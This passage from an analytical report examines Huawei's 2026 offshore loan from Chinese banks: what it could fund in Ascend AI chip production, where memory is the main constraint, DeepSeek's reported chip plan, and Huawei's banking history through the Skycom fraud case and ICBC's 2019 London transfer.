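|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 121.4 | about 22 days of spending |
| Rise in inventory | 82.5 | 18% |
| Profit distributions | 74.7 | 20% |
| Cash used by ordinary business | 39.9 | 38% |
| Cash on 30 June | 154.9 | 10% |
| Bank loans on 30 June | 257.0 | 6% |

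The fourth row is probably the most useful for judging how much the loan can help. If Huawei's business used as much cash in the second half of 2026 as in the first, the loan would cover about ten weeks of the shortfall.

Huawei's finances after June are only partly known without accounts for the first nine months. If Huawei has drawn the whole October loan, that loan and the August bonds provided 23 billion yuan of new long-term money, well over half of the cash its business used in the first half of the year. Rising phone sales should have brought in some cash, but memory was still getting more expensive, and Huawei may have kept buying parts as fast as it sold them.

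## What the money can buy: making Ascend chips and DeepSeek's order for 160,000

Huawei's newest AI chip costs $16,000, according to reporting in Taiwan. At that price, the 15 billion yuan loan would cover about 141,000 chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reportedly plans to install at least 160,000. Money can raise output at some steps of production, but memory was too scarce in 2026 for Huawei to turn the loan into that many extra chips.

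### The Ascend 950 generation

Huawei makes the Ascend 950 in two versions, with the same processor and different memory. When somebody sends a question to an AI model, the chips first process the whole question at once, a stage called prefill. They then produce the answer piece by piece, a stage called decode. Prefill takes a lot of calculation. Decode depends more on fast memory, because the chips have to fetch the model's internal numbers again for each new piece of text. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, while the faster memory of the 950DT suits decode. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives these specifications:

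| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Operations a second, 8-bit arithmetic | 1 million billion | 1 million billion |
| Operations a second, 4-bit arithmetic | 2 million billion | 2 million billion |
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB (96 GB in a smaller version) |
| Data from memory | 1.6 TB a second | 4 TB a second |
| Timing | In mass production in the first quarter of 2026 | Due in the fourth quarter of 2026 |

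Nvidia's B300 does 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations a second as the 950DT and gets data from memory twice as fast. The 950 is also slower at arithmetic than Huawei's 910C from the year before. Epoch AI rates the 910C at about 0.76 of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and the 950 at about 0.5. Huawei gave up some speed to make the 950 easier to manufacture.

Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, announced on 17 September that the next-generation 960DT would launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT, the version for training models, is three quarters ahead of the earlier schedule, as Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. If Huawei keeps to these dates, the 950DT will have a successor within about six months of its release, and parts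 that fit only the 950DT could quickly lose value.

### From design to wafer

HiSilicon designs the chips. Huawei doesn't publish what its design work costs. More money would certainly pay for more engineers, but they would still have to design for the factories Huawei can use.

A chip factory prints many copies of a processor on a silicon wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Tiny defects ruin some of the dies, and larger dies are more likely to contain one. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Huawei shrank the dies to about 400 square millimetres for the 950.

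Epoch AI illustrates the effect of die size using a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip, assuming that 70% of its dies work. If defects are equally common per square millimetre on larger dies, about 35% of the 400-square-millimetre dies would work and 18% of the 665-square-millimetre ones. Ignoring waste at the edge, a standard wafer would then yield 62 working dies of the smaller size or 19 of the larger, enough for 31 Ascend 950s or nine 910Cs at two dies per chip. The real percentages are secret, and designers can sometimes save a faulty die by switching off the broken part, but the example explains why Huawei accepted a slower processor.

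Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, prints these wafers. US export controls keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon. It has to build up fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's latest chips. SMIC can spend money on more of the older machines, but no Chinese borrower can buy the newer ones.

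Even so, wafer supply was probably not the main constraint on Ascend in 2026. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected SMIC to have advanced capacity of nearly 50,000 wafers a month in 2025, and more after that. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. At 31 chips per wafer, with one chip in five lost in later assembly, that would take about 3,600 wafers a month. If each wafer yielded only a quarter as many working chips, it would take 14,400. SMIC also has to make phone chips and serve other customers, and not all its advanced lines can make the 950, but even 14,400 is less than a third of its expected capacity.

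How much Huawei pays SMIC is unknown, but an earlier purchase gives a rough idea of wafer costs. Epoch AI writes that Huawei got round US export controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company. SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC supplied 2.9 million dies. If both figures describe the same wafers, each die cost about $170, or $340 for the two in a 910C. SMIC's dies must cost more, since its process is slower and wastes more silicon, but the processor probably still accounts for a small part of the chip's $16,000 price.

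### Memory is the main limit

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data through thousands of short wires. Nvidia buys it from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The US government restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks by then. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

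That leaves Huawei dependent on two Chinese manufacturers: CXMT, the country's largest memory company, and the much smaller XMC. SemiAnalysis, whose estimates Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT to go from 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Each wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip, so memory that CXMT began making on the day Bloomberg reported the loan would reach customers in late March 2027 at the earliest.

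Huawei could afford far more memory than it can get. At Epoch AI's deliberately low price of $15 per gigabyte, the 144 GB in a 950DT costs $2,160. Memory for DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would cost $346 million, or 15% of the loan. At three times the price, it would still cost less than half of the loan.

Huawei could outbid other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, for CXMT's high-bandwidth memory. But Epoch AI assumes that Huawei already gets 75% of that output, and raising its share to 85% would be enough for only about 28,000 more chips at 2026 volumes. Paying CXMT in advance would help it expand, but the benefit would come later. Huawei could also buy smuggled memory, which would add to its supply but create a legal risk for everyone involved.

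The 950PR avoids the shortage, probably by using memory closer to the kind in phones, which is slower but which CXMT already makes in large amounts. Epoch AI infers this partly from a picture said to show the chip, in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be the high-bandwidth type. If so, extra money can raise output of the 950PR much more easily than output of the 950DT. Huawei still has to compete with phone makers for the memory, at prices that have been rising all year, and some of its inventory build-up may be meant to secure supplies.

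### Packaging and linked systems

The next step is packaging, which joins the processor dies and memory on a base full of fine wiring. Chinese companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have long experience of this work, although it isn't clear which of them package Ascend chips. Extra money for equipment should raise packaging output, as long as there is memory to package.

A failure at this stage can waste all the good parts in the package. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages succeed. At that rate, Huawei would need parts for 200,000 chips to deliver 160,000, and the memory alone in the 40,000 failed packages would cost about $86 million at $15 per gigabyte.

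Huawei then mounts the chips on boards and links them into systems. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of the older 910Cs across 16 racks. Huawei said at its annual conference in September that customers had installed more than 1,000 linked 910C systems, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The 1,024-card Atlas 950 SuperPoD that Huawei showed in July is one of eight blocks that make up a full system of 8,192 chips, which is due in the fourth quarter of 2026.

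At $16,000 a chip, the processors in one full system would sell for $131 million, excluding racks, cables and optical links. A loan would let Huawei build several of these systems at once.

Whether 8,192 weaker chips can do the work of fewer strong ones depends on the network between them. In Nvidia's current racks, any of 72 chips can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's larger system can't do this because distant chips have to share links that may become congested, so programmers need to keep most traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published measurements that would show how well this works.

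### How many chips Huawei will make in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, up from 800,000 in 2025. It worked out how many chips each source of memory could support and added them up:

| Chip | Source of memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign memory, with some saved by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 |
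| 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled memory | 80,000 |

The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million. The match is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because half of Epoch AI's total, the figure for the 950PR, is also a Huawei plan, reported by the technology site Tom's Hardware. The last row is the least certain, since Epoch AI based it on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors and calls it highly speculative.

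The same group estimates that Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, each far more powerful than Huawei's. Somala and Bye's summary of the study, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026), puts Huawei's total computing output at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, or the equivalent of 880,000 H100s against 23 million.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is more pessimistic, arguing that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, since 100 times 880,000 is 88 million, nearly four times what Nvidia will make in 2026. The claim is closer to Epoch AI's figures if it counts only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, for which Epoch AI puts the 2026 gap at nearly 200 times. Both agree that Huawei is far behind, but Epoch AI's estimate is better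 to use because Epoch AI states its assumptions.

The revenue forecast is less well sourced. China Money Network wrote on 24 July that Huawei would make about $12 billion from chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Its page lists a Fox News article as the original and doesn't name the forecaster. The figures may well have come from Huawei or an analyst.

The forecast of $12 billion is about 80 billion yuan, or 9% of Huawei's total revenue in 2025. Dividing it by 1.5 million chips gives $8,000 each, half the reported price of a 950DT. The simpler 950PR is presumably cheaper, which would bring down the average. Huawei also keeps some chips for its own data centres, and these bring in rent over several years instead of a sale price. The forecast could also be too low.

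### Shorter signal paths

In the long term, Huawei plans to address SMIC's limits by reducing the time that signals spend travelling. He Tingbo, the head of HiSilicon, presented this approach in May 2026 as the "Tau law", after the Greek letter engineers use for a time constant. According to 凤凰网, Huawei expects its best chips to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Manufacturers use nanometre figures to label generations of technology, and SMIC's current generation is about 7 nanometres.

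The main method is LogicFolding, which splits a processor into two stacked layers. Some signals can then travel a short distance between layers instead of a long one across the die. Huawei is starting with a phone chip in autumn 2026, which it reports has 54% more transistors per square millimetre and uses 41% less power.

An AI chip is much harder to fold than a phone chip. It gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip. Both layers also have to work, and larger dies are more likely to have defects. On Epoch AI's assumption about defects, about half of the stacks made from small phone dies would be good, but only about 1% of those made from 800-square-millimetre dies. Nvidia is expected to stack its processors in 2028, using a denser process. Huawei doesn't plan to fold an Ascend chip until 2030, so LogicFolding won't help it fill current orders, although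 a seven-year loan would run long enough to help pay for the technology's development.

### DeepSeek's 160,000 chips

Bloomberg first reported DeepSeek's plan, and other outlets were repeating it by 4 September 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), people familiar with the matter said DeepSeek would install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre it is building. The chips would fill only part of the site, which is meant eventually to use gigawatt-scale power. The timing depends on how fast Huawei can make the chips, as The News International's *DeepSeek plans massive Huawei chip order for Mongolia data center* (2026) also reported.

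Neither account mentions a signed contract, so "order" may be too strong a word. The price is even less certain. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) cites an estimate from the Taiwanese site 科技新報 of $2.56 billion in total, or $16,000 per chip. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 per chip but notes that no authoritative figure exists.

DeepSeek plans to use the chips to answer users' questions and currently has no plan to train models on them. It previously tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and training puts more strain on it because thousands of chips have to work on one job for weeks.

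Running finished models on Ascend seems to be going better. In December 2026 DeepSeek said Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. That is stronger evidence of demand than a reported plan, although "substantial" could mean a tenth of the traffic or most of it.

DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would be half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Epoch's estimate assumes the smaller 96 GB version. If every customer wanted 144 GB, the same memory would be enough for only about 213,000 chips, and DeepSeek would need three-quarters of them. Since the 950DT was not due until the fourth quarter and Huawei has other customers, most of DeepSeek's chips will probably arrive in 2027.

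Huawei also cannot meet demand from elsewhere in China. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported on 21 September that the company had postponed selling its AI chips abroad. US guidance on using Ascend chips would have deterred many foreign buyers anyway. Huawei can still rent out Ascend computing power to overseas customers, as it planned to do from 30 November, but it has so few chips to spare that it seems less likely to spend the loan on a large build-up of Ascend servers abroad.

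### Horinger, a different site in Inner Mongolia

Huawei has its own AI data centre in Inner Mongolia, at Horinger in the regional capital, Hohhot. It is almost certainly not the site in the DeepSeek story, because Huawei owns the chips at Horinger and DeepSeek is building its own data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists only the older 910B and 910C chips there. The one building planned for Ascend 950s would have room for 100,000, fewer than the 160,000 DeepSeek ordered, and Epoch AI does not expect it to open until February 2028.

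In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from satellite images that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a building show how much power its computers can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Blurred fan blades and what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower suggested that three of the four were running.

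To convert power into a number of chips, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. This gave about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. They estimate with 90% confidence that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000 H100 equivalents. If the figure for Colossus 2 is held fixed, that range is about 3% to 12% of it, so 7% is a rough middle value. The method also can't detect chips that Huawei has installed but isn't using.

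Each 950DT has about half the arithmetic capacity of an H100, so DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would have almost exactly the same capacity as Horinger, but only about 7% of Colossus 2's. The chips would probably need about 280 megawatts, judging by Epoch AI's projection for the planned Horinger building. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger now uses 170 megawatts for computing.

Epoch AI puts the cost of Horinger so far at $6.4 billion, nearly three times the loan, and expects it to reach $13.3 billion by early 2028. These estimates are about $38 million per megawatt at every stage, so they probably come from a standard rate rather than Huawei's actual spending. Because Huawei gets its own chips at cost, it may have paid much less. But it still has to fund a data centre long before customers' rent covers the cost.

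### Nvidia's halt and Beijing's import limits

The halt Nvidia announced in November covered its Hopper chips, which include the H200, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Washington had earlier approved sales of the H200 to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, Reuters reports. But by November the Chinese government had restricted imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland.

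Those 600,000 H200s equal about two-thirds of the computing power Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, given that an H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100. Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it, according to Epoch AI, so Huawei's market in China depends partly on a decision in Beijing. Officials could reverse that decision, and the chips are a short drive from the border.

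A reversal might not hurt Huawei much at first, because it already has more orders than it can fill. It would matter more later in the seven-year loan, when CXMT is making more memory and Huawei has more chips to sell. Continued import limits would make Huawei and its banks more confident that Chinese customers will buy all the chips Huawei can make.

### How many chips 15 billion yuan would cover

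The calculation below divides the loan, converted to $2.25 billion, by the price or production cost of one 950DT. The first two rows use the sale prices from 科技新報 and Epoch AI. Huawei pays only the production cost, which is lower but unknown, so the third row uses an invented figure of half the lower sale price.

| Basis | Cost per chip | Chips covered by the loan | Share of DeepSeek's 160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
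| Price reported in Taiwan | $16,000 | 141,000 | 88% |
| Price assumed by Epoch AI | $20,000 | 112,500 | 70% |
| Invented production cost | $8,000 | 281,000 | 176% |

Under the third row's assumption, the loan could pay for nearly all the 950DTs that Huawei is expected to make in 2026. If customers paid six months after Huawei bought the parts, Huawei could spend the same 15 billion yuan twice in a year and finance about 560,000 chips, far more than it has memory for. A deposit from DeepSeek would let the loan finance even more chips.

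The loan would pay for much less if Huawei kept the chips and rented out their computing power. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 million per megawatt, 15 billion yuan would build about 59 megawatts of data centre, roughly a third of the capacity running at Horinger. Huawei would also take years to recover the money.

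## Huawei and its banks from 2018 to 2020

In 2018, most of Huawei's offshore lenders were foreign, but all six banks that lent to it in October 2026 are Chinese. The change came between September 2018 and July 2019, when Canadian police arrested Huawei's finance chief, US prosecutors charged the company with deceiving banks, and the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List.

### From 25 foreign lenders to none

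In December 2017 Huawei took out a $1.5 billion syndicated loan from 27 banks, 25 of them non-Chinese, according to TechGraph's *Huawei Technologies gauges interest among lenders for a loan up to $1.5bn*. In September 2018 it borrowed another $1.5 billion for five years through a club loan from ten banks, seven of them international. A club loan has few lenders by design, so the drop from 25 foreign banks to seven doesn't show that the others had become unwilling to lend to Huawei.

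Five Chinese banks then lent Huawei 14 billion yuan, or about $2 billion. BusinessLIVE dates the loan to about four months before late May 2019, or around January. It was probably onshore, since it was in yuan and the article describes only the September loan as offshore. The loan was large next to Huawei's existing bank debt. At the end of 2018 Huawei had 37 billion yuan of unsecured bank loans. Only 2.8 billion yuan of that was due within a year, so it had little bank debt to refinance, unlike in 2026.

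In July 2019 Huawei borrowed offshore again, raising about HK$11.7 billion ($1.5 billion) from Chinese banks alone. According to *Huawei’s unusual US$1.5 bil loan involves only Chinese banks*, a Bloomberg story carried by Free Malaysia Today from just before the deal closed, Huawei had never before raised an offshore syndicated loan without at least one international bank. The interest rate on offer was 130 basis points for five years, or 160 for seven, over the Hong Kong interbank offered rate (Hibor), at which banks in Hong Kong lend Hong Kong dollars to one another. The deal took two months and was so secretive that the number of lenders remained unclear.

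By late November 2019 Huawei was asking banks for up to $1.5 billion more on much the same terms, and it hoped to complete the loan by the end of the year. 观察者网 dates a HK$11.8 billion loan to 2020. This is probably the same loan, completed a little late, since HK$11.8 billion was worth about $1.5 billion.

| Date | Amount | Tenor | Price over benchmark | Lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | $1.5 billion | Unknown | Unknown | 27 banks, 25 of them not Chinese |
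| September 2018 | $1.5 billion | Five years | Lower than in July 2019 | Ten banks, seven of them international |
| About January 2019 | 14 billion yuan | Unknown | Unknown | Five Chinese banks |
| July 2019 | HK$11.7 billion | Five and seven years | About 130 and 160 basis points | Chinese banks, number unknown |
| 2020 | HK$11.8 billion | Probably five and seven years | Probably about 130 and 160 basis points | Unknown |

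### The price of years six and seven

The 130 and 160 basis points are "all-in" prices, meaning the margin plus the upfront fee spread over the life of the loan. Huawei was to repay each part in full at the end of its term. On $1.5 billion, 130 basis points come to $19.5 million a year and 160 to $24 million, on top of Hibor. The actual figure is somewhere between the two, but how much Huawei borrowed for each period isn't known.

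The gap between the two prices gives some idea of how the banks saw years six and seven. A bank that lent for five years at 130 basis points above Hibor would earn 650 basis points over the life of the loan, and one that lent for seven years at 160 would earn 1,120. The two extra years therefore add 470, or 235 a year, ignoring the lower value of money received later. That is nearly twice the 130 a year for the first five. Banks charge most borrowers more for longer loans, so only part of the difference, if any, reflects fear of US sanctions.

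The five-year price was also higher than the one Huawei paid in September 2018, although Free Malaysia Today doesn't give the earlier figure. Huawei's business was still growing fast, so the increase probably had more to do with its legal position and the smaller number of banks willing to lend than with its sales. Loan prices across the market may also have changed.

The price of the 2026 loan is secret. If the six banks charged 160 basis points over their benchmark, Huawei would pay 240 million yuan a year more than it would at the benchmark rate. But the Hong Kong dollar and offshore yuan markets have different benchmarks, and seven more years of sanctions could have raised or lowered the price. Chinese banks have had longer to see that Huawei can survive without American parts, though Huawei also has much more debt.

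### Skycom and the accusation of bank fraud

The US case about Huawei's banks centres on Skycom, a company registered in Hong Kong that did most of its business in Iran. According to the US Justice Department's indictment, Skycom functioned as Huawei's Iranian subsidiary, and in November 2007 one Huawei subsidiary transferred its Skycom shares to another. Prosecutors therefore treated Huawei's later claim to have sold the company as false.

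Skycom's ownership mattered to banks because American sanctions barred US banks from handling payments for most business with Iran. When a company in Hong Kong pays another company in dollars, the payment normally passes through a US bank. A bank that knew Skycom was Huawei's Iranian operation would have had to stop its dollar payments or break the law. Between 2010 and 2014, one bank cleared more than $100 million of Skycom-related transactions through the US, according to *Chinese telecommunications conglomerate Huawei and Huawei CFO Wanzhou Meng charged*, a release from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

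HSBC and Standard Chartered, two of Huawei's largest international banks, kept it as a client after it denied news reports linking it to sales of surveillance equipment in Iran. Senior bankers told the jury in New York about this in autumn 2026, according to MLex's *HSBC, StanChart kept Huawei as client after it denied Iran reports*.

HSBC investigated Huawei's links to Skycom in late 2016 and 2017 as part of its effort to persuade the Justice Department to dismiss criminal charges against the bank for breaching US sanctions. It found that Huawei and Skycom had kept close financial ties for years after the supposed sale, according to Reuters' *HSBC probe helped lead to U.S. charges against Huawei CFO*.

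In 2017 one bank decided that Huawei was too risky and ended its relationship with the company worldwide. Matthew Whitaker, then acting US attorney general, later alleged that Huawei had told other banks that it was the one ending the relationship, so that they would keep or expand their business with it. HSToday's *Acting Attorney General Matthew Whitaker announces national security related criminal charges* reproduces his remarks, which don't name the bank. It may have been HSBC, given its investigation that year, but this is a guess.

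For a lender, such an allegation is worse than one about stolen technology, because a bank that makes an unsecured loan has to rely on what the borrower says about its subsidiaries, debts and plans for the money.

In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and Ren Zhengfei's daughter, in Vancouver at the request of the US. US prosecutors accused her of misleading HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran. On 28 January 2019 the Justice Department made public an indictment of Huawei for fraud, sanctions violations and other crimes. In May the US added Huawei to the Entity List. Huawei's dollar bonds fell to a three-month low, and one of Asia's best-performing bond managers sold his holdings, BusinessLIVE reported.

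### The criminal case in December 2026

Prosecutors widened their allegations against Huawei after the January 2019 indictment. Meng returned to China in 2021 in an exchange that also freed two Canadians whom China had detained, and the US dropped its charges against her, but the case against Huawei continued. In July 2025, Judge Ann Donnelly refused to dismiss a 16-count indictment against the company, the Associated Press (2025) reported.

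Jury selection began on 8 September 2026 (Associated Press, 2026). The jury convicted Huawei on most of the counts on 24 November, and the court is due to sentence it in September 2027. The penalties could run to billions of dollars, according to *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026). Each billion dollars would equal about 4% of the cash Huawei held in June 2026.

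Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, told the jury that prosecutors had relied on facts "ripped out of context" and on former employees with a grudge. Defendants in US federal courts normally appeal after sentencing, so Huawei's planned appeal could keep the case going well into the loan's seven-year term.

Bloomberg reported that loan on 22 October, more than a month before the verdict. The six banks therefore agreed to lend without knowing whether the jury would find that Huawei had defrauded other banks. Many loan contracts let lenders demand early repayment if the borrower fails to pay a large court judgment, and the six banks may have protected themselves with such a clause.

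### A Saturday transfer at ICBC's London branch

ICBC, one of the three named lenders in the 2026 loan, helped Huawei move a large sum out of Britain in the week of the 2019 indictment. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reconstructed the transfer from 4.8 million confidential records from ICBC's London branch and a subsidiary at the same address. The records date from 2005 to 2024 (Alecci, 2026, *ICBC serves firms linked to oligarchs, autocrats to push China’s agenda*).

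*ICBC helped Huawei spirit $1B out of London days after US indictment* (Alecci, 2026) reports that nine bankers came to work early on Saturday 2 February 2019, five days after the indictment became public, because their managers wanted them to send $1.3 billion to China for Huawei. Huawei described the money as "emergency cash", and the bankers sent it within hours. One of them, Chenhu Liu, later told an internal auditor that the reason for the hurry was "probably the negative news".

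*调查揭中国工行助华为紧急汇回13亿美元* (2026), 大纪元's summary of ICIJ's findings, gives more details. 大纪元, known in English as the Epoch Times, is fiercely hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, so its choice of details may be one-sided, but its account agrees with ICIJ's own articles on the date, the amount and the nine bankers.

By that account, senior managers and compliance staff in London had agreed after the indictment to suspend business with Huawei. They wanted enough information from the company to judge whether its deposits could be connected to the alleged crimes, but Huawei didn't provide it. On the evening of Friday 1 February, its representatives came to the branch and asked to withdraw all of its British subsidiary's deposits as soon as possible.

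Two London executives tried to stop the withdrawal because it would hurt the branch. The branch's total customer deposits had grown by about 66% after Huawei's subsidiary opened its account. If Huawei supplied all of that growth, it held about 40% of the deposits. But ICBC's head office in Beijing had already approved the transfer and ordered London to make it. At 8 a.m. on Saturday, Beijing executives promised the nine bankers on a conference call that the branch would have enough money to keep operating. The bankers then sent Huawei's deposits to its account in Shenzhen.

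The branch's compliance team heard about the transfer on Monday. Under British law, the branch's money laundering reporting officer, Eric Guegan, was responsible for deciding whether to report a suspicious payment to the National Crime Agency. A bank that suspects it holds the proceeds of crime normally needs the agency's consent before paying them out. Nobody has shown that Huawei's deposits were the proceeds of crime, but the London bankers sent the money before Guegan could consider whether to report it, and despite the agreement to wait for Huawei's answers.

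Guegan spent the next two weeks questioning the people involved. He wrote that calling in staff on a Saturday to make large payments increased the risk of fraud, and that the bank should have investigated before releasing the money. He thought Huawei might have been trying to move the money home before US sanctions investigators could freeze it. When he recommended closer checks on Huawei, the branch's general manager replied 15 minutes later that head office wanted to keep doing business with the company.

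Starkman (2026) calls the transfer "not illegal" in *About the China Capital investigation*, as Alecci does. Huawei was withdrawing its own deposits and had been charged but not convicted at that point. ICIJ criticizes the branch for bypassing ordinary banking protocols to please its head office.

ICIJ's headline gives $1 billion and its text $1.3 billion for the same transfer. The larger figure is the one to use, since the headline figure is most likely rounded. A pound cost about $1.31 at the time, so $1.3 billion was also almost exactly £1 billion, which may have contributed to the headline figure.

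大纪元 gives no reply from ICBC and, from Huawei, only a denial of wrongdoing in the US case.

### Head office and a "strategic client"

Later events at the London branch suggest that the Saturday transfer wasn't a lapse by a few hurried bankers. Within weeks, an outside firm that the branch had hired to check its customers rated Huawei an extremely high risk, but the branch kept the account. Guegan complained in his final report of a sustained effort by senior managers to keep Huawei's business, and he resigned in October 2019.

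In 2023 Huawei complained that the London branch's checks were delaying its payments. A manager in Beijing warned the branch that ICBC's wider relationship with Huawei could suffer, and the branch agreed to make payments first and ask for the supporting documents later. After the Entity List decision, ICBC also opened accounts for Huawei in Sydney and Frankfurt and became a lead underwriter of about $850 million of Huawei's bonds in mainland China. All this comes from 大纪元's summary.

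ICBC's overseas offices had little power to resist. A branch is legally part of the same company as its head office, so its managers have no separate board to appeal to. David Weber, an accounting professor and former chief investigator at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sees this as a general weakness in how countries supervise foreign banks. He told ICIJ that a head office can use its branches to override local compliance staff (Alecci, 2026, *China Capital stories reveal how ICBC advanced China’s political goals*).

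ICIJ reads the records as evidence that ICBC puts the Chinese state's aims ahead of normal banking. That is plausible, since ICBC's files class Huawei as a "strategic client". But Huawei was also among the London branch's most important depositors, and any bank might bend its rules for a customer of that size. The records rarely show which of the two motives led ICBC to act. Still, they make it hard to treat ICBC's part in the 2026 loan as an independent judgement that Huawei is a safe borrower. Bank of China and China Construction Bank may have checked Huawei more carefully, but the ICBC files do not show whether they did.

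### Why only Chinese banks lent in 2019

In July 2019, Cindy Lam, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, gave two possible reasons why foreign banks were not lending to Huawei. Some might be holding back because the US restrictions were so uncertain, she said, and Huawei could do without them if Chinese banks would lend.

The best evidence that banks refused Huawei comes from a Hong Kong banker at an international bank. When Huawei returned in November 2019, the banker said, "we're not giving a straight ‘No’ like last time", but added that the bank was still very cautious. So Huawei had asked at least one foreign bank to join the July loan, and that bank had turned it down. The higher price also fits this explanation, since Huawei had fewer banks competing to lend to it.

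There is also good evidence that Huawei could manage without them. In May it was seeking about $1 billion, and by July Chinese banks were providing $1.5 billion. It had far more cash than debt. Its revenue rose 24.4% in the first nine months of 2019, and in the third quarter it sold 66% more smartphones in China than a year earlier. A Hong Kong banker at a Chinese bank made the same point in November, though the bank stood to gain if Huawei could not borrow elsewhere.

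The foreign banks were more likely missing because they refused to lend than because Huawei had stopped wanting them, since Huawei approached foreign lenders again in November. By then conditions looked better, because the US government had just extended a temporary reprieve for some sales to Huawei and had given Microsoft a licence to supply it with software. TechGraph still described some international lenders as hesitant. Their absence did little damage because Huawei was strong and had Chinese lenders.

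Huawei's approaches to multinational banks before the 2026 loan look much like those of November 2019. It may need foreign banks less now, however. In August 2026 it could sell three-year bonds in mainland China at about 1.5% interest, a rate a foreign bank would struggle to match even if its lawyers had no objections. In 2019 a foreign banker said publicly that Huawei had approached the bank and been refused, but none has said so about the 2026 loan.

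Huawei's choice of currency has changed along with its lenders. It considered US dollars in May 2019, chose Hong Kong dollars that July, and borrowed offshore yuan in 2026. Payments in Hong Kong dollars or yuan don't normally pass through American banks. After the Skycom case, both Huawei and its lenders had reason to prefer such payments, though neither has said this is why the currency changed.

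### Offshore borrowing between 2020 and 2026

Bloomberg's data contain no offshore loan to Huawei between its HK$11.8 billion loan in 2020 and the October 2026 deal. Huawei may still have borrowed abroad in that time, for example from a Chinese bank's foreign branch. Journalists and data companies can easily miss a loan from a single bank, because it doesn't have to be marketed to other lenders.

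Most of Huawei's new bank debt probably came from mainland China. Its bank loans reached 257.0 billion yuan in June 2026, about seven times the 37 billion yuan of unsecured loans it had at the end of 2018. The comparison is rough because the later figure may include secured loans, but small private loans abroad could hardly explain an increase that large.

The terms of the 2019 loan also suggest that Huawei may have timed the new loan to help repay older ones. Huawei was to repay each part of the July 2019 loan in full at the end of its term, so the seven-year part fell due around July 2026, three months before Bloomberg reported the new loan. The seven-year part of the 2020 loan, if it had one, falls due in 2027. The two loans totaled HK$23.5 billion, or about 20 billion yuan at the exchange rate of October 2026. If Huawei took half of each for seven years, it had about 10 billion yuan of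 offshore loans to repay within roughly a year.

The new loan could therefore partly replace old offshore loans from Chinese banks, perhaps including some of the banks that made the new one. Huawei may have had less old debt to replace, however, if it repaid those loans early or borrowed most of the money for five years. If the October loan did refinance old debt, it provided less than 15 billion yuan of new money for chips.

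## What US rules say about lending to Huawei

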